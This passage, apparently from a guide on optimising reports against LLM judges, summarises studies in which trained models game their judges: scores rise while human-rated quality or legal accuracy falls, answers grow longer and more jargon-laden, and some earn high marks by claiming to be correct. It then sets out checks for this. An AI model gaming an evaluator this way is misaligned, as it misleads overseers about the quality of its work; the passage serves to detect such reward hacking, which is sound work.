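*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) improved the judge before training a model on its scores. Ordinary LLM judges preferred a model's version of a research paper section to a human expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. The researchers then developed rubrics that favoured the experts' sections and trained a model on the new scores. In a blind comparison on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2.

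People may see a smaller improvement from training than LLM judges do. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of LLM judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of comparisons and the original in 13.3%. A majority of the non-expert human annotators preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, with more ties.

A judge can also help by choosing feedback instead of drafts. In *FeedEval* (2026), a small model revised 300 essays twice, once with feedback that an LLM evaluator had rated highly and once with feedback it had rated poorly. Education experts preferred the essays revised with the highly rated feedback in 70.3% of cases.

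These comparisons show that the final version was better than the alternative, but they don't show whether an earlier version would have been better still. They support trying a few rounds of revision, especially if the instructions forbid changing the facts, but they don't support revising until the score stops rising.

### Checks on optimised reports

The most important check is to collect new human ratings of the optimised reports. The raters should see original and optimised versions in random order, without labels. Preferably, nobody should rate two versions of the same report, a rule Pan and colleagues followed. The organisation should have people rate versions from several stages of the optimisation, since the best one may come from the middle.

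Having three raters read each of twenty original reports and their twenty optimised versions would take about 90 hours in total. In the running example, this would measure the average change to within about half a point, which is enough to detect a gain of 0.75 points or a serious decline, but not a small improvement.

The next step is to compare the human gain with the rise in the judge's score. If the judge picks the best of ten drafts and spreads its scores as widely as the panel does, its score for the chosen draft will be about 1.9 points above average, while the expected human gain is 0.75 points. That gap is normal for a correlation of 0.40. If the judge's score keeps rising from round to round while human ratings stay flat, the writer is exploiting the judge.

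Some of the rise may also be noise. Hatzel and colleagues had an LLM make superficial edits to papers over ten rounds, guided by LLM reviews. The review score rose for 36% of papers and fell for 22%. But when they scored the unedited papers again, the score rose for 27% and fell for 28%. Rescoring some unedited reports alongside the edited ones would help an organisation estimate how much of a rise is noise.

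A second judge costs less than human raters and can score every round. It should come from a different model family, and its scores should not be used to choose or revise reports, or the reports will be optimised for those scores too. It should also have different instructions, because a second judge with the same rubric would have missed the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, the first round of training raised the model's score on the training rubric from 8.1 to 11.0, where 10 was the human experts' level, but its score on a rubric not yet used for training fell from 10.4 to 7.0.

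If the organisation suspects a particular trick, it can have the judge rescore the same texts with instructions not to reward that trick. *OPD Before RL* (2026) did this with answers that earned high scores by claiming to be correct, and their mean score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42.

A second judge can agree with people on optimised text. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), GPT-5-nano preferred the trained model's answers in 68.5% of 200 comparisons from across a training run, and two human annotators did so in 70.0% and 71.5%. But that run used a method designed to prevent over-optimisation, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5-nano would have detected a failure.

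Length and style are the easiest to track, because a script can count words, headings, citations and hedging phrases after each round. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model during training on legal questions. The training score rose while accuracy on 320 test examples dropped by 43 percentage points. The answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through training.

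Longer reports aren't necessarily worse, so a change in style is only a reason to look more closely. Wang and colleagues also measured how common the rewarded feature was among the highest-scoring answers. An organisation can do something similar by comparing the ten best-scored reports from the first and latest rounds. If the latest ones all have longer summaries or more confident conclusions, it should send them to human raters before starting another round.
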